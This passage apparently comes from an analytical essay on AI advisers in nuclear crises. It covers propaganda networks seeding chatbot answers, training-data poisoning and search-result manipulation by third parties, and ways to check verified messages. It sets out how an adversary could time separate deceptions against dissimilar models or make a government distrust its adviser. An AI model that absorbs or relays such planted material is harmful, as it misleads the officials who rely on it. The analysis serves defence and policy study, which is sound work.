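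The two figures conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was already pushing, and in some prompts it treated the false story as true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. Alyukov and colleagues used different questions and fewer chatbots. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it gains if the problem looks serious. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions, and the higher one to how they answer users who already half believe the story.

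Neither figure is reassuring about the first hours of a crisis, when reliable outlets have published little. A sudden event creates the kind of gap that Alyukov and colleagues describe. In the ferry case, false accounts of a missile could be online before any reporter reaches the harbour. Zhang and Stadie's finding that models making forecasts rarely question what they have retrieved is another reason for concern.

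The two studies don't establish whether the propaganda entered the models' training data or only their search results. They also provide little evidence about rival states, because neither included a Chinese chatbot.

### What does a shared flaw add?

In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party spreads false reports that State A is moving its mobile nuclear launchers, and State B strikes first because it can't tell whether the reports are true. A flaw shared by both sides' advisers would give the third party almost no extra advantage here, because it only needs to deceive B, and A knows where its own launchers are whatever its adviser concludes.

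A government is hard to deceive about its own actions, so a third party can fool both sides only about something that neither controls or fully understands, such as the sinking of the ferry. A shared flaw can do real harm in such cases because it leaves neither side able to calm the other, as in the earlier false-alarm example. If only A's adviser mistakes the sinking for a missile strike, B can invite A to inspect the wreck, but nobody makes that offer if both advisers make the same mistake. The 2016 report about Israel shows how much the calm side can matter, because Israel's government knew that it had made no threat and could correct the story instead of answering Asif's warning with one of its own.

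Choosing a different model from the rival's gives less protection against deliberate deception than against accidents. Two dissimilar advisers seldom err by chance in the same crisis, as the earlier arithmetic on joint errors showed, but a third party can prepare a separate deception for each and time them together. If the advisers share a flaw, the third party needs only one deception. This probably matters little to a state with a large intelligence service and much more to a small group, which might manage one deception but not two.

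### What stands in the way

The most sensitive government systems run on networks with no connection to the internet, so a false story published during a crisis can't reach them directly. Isolation is weaker protection against planted training data, because a model learns from the web before anyone installs it on a classified network. Wehsener and colleagues also point out that the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear programme even though its target computers were isolated, and that outside contractors are often easier to attack than the defence ministries they work for. Staff can also bring a false story onto an isolated network themselves. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was using both open sources and classified intelligence.

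Planting text in training data is less useful to a third party because it has to be done early. The text must be on the web when a developer collects its data, which may be a year or more before the crisis, so the third party would have to guess what the rivals will be arguing about and which release each will be using. The third party can post false documents for a search engine to find on the day of the crisis, but staff can block unknown websites or check the information on them.

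Secret intelligence gives each government a further check, and sometimes the two rivals can compare what they know. In 1977 the Soviet Union discovered a nuclear test site that South Africa had built in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and although the superpowers distrusted each other deeply, the Americans were able to confirm the discovery with their own satellite. Both governments then pressed South Africa not to go ahead with the test.

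Fear of planted data can also weaken these checks. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, players kept asking how they could be sure nobody had tampered with their systems, especially when they relied on a single system that merged many sources. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others doubted that this was technically possible. Wehsener and colleagues warn that such doubts could lead officials to distrust a system when it is right and trust it when it is wrong. A third party might therefore paralyse a government by convincing it that its adviser is compromised, without changing the adviser's reports.

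The third party would also have little control over the result. It can't see either government's instructions to its adviser, or know whether a leader will read the answer. Johnson accepts that his scenarios could end harmlessly, for example if software detects the false material or one government reassures the other through a private channel. The false story might also mislead the third party's own advisers, since they draw on the same web. And a nuclear war would probably harm the third party too.

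It is harder to judge how much the risk of being caught deters anyone. Johnson stresses that cyberattacks are difficult to trace, and expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about their rival before investigating. But a campaign that works by publishing text leaves that text as evidence, and researchers identified the Pravda network from its public websites. A state with cities and trade to lose has reason to fear discovery even months later, though a group that wants a catastrophe may not care.

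Some proposed safeguards would work no matter who is behind the deception. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which includes replies from American and Chinese experts, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl suggests that Washington and Beijing agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, and promise never to fake each other's communications with AI. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese experts, wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a real system failure from a hostile act. The promise would bind only the two governments, but verification would expose a forged message from any source. Verification would help less in the ferry case, because A could be certain that B's denial came from B and still not believe it. A government that had fired the missile would deny it too.
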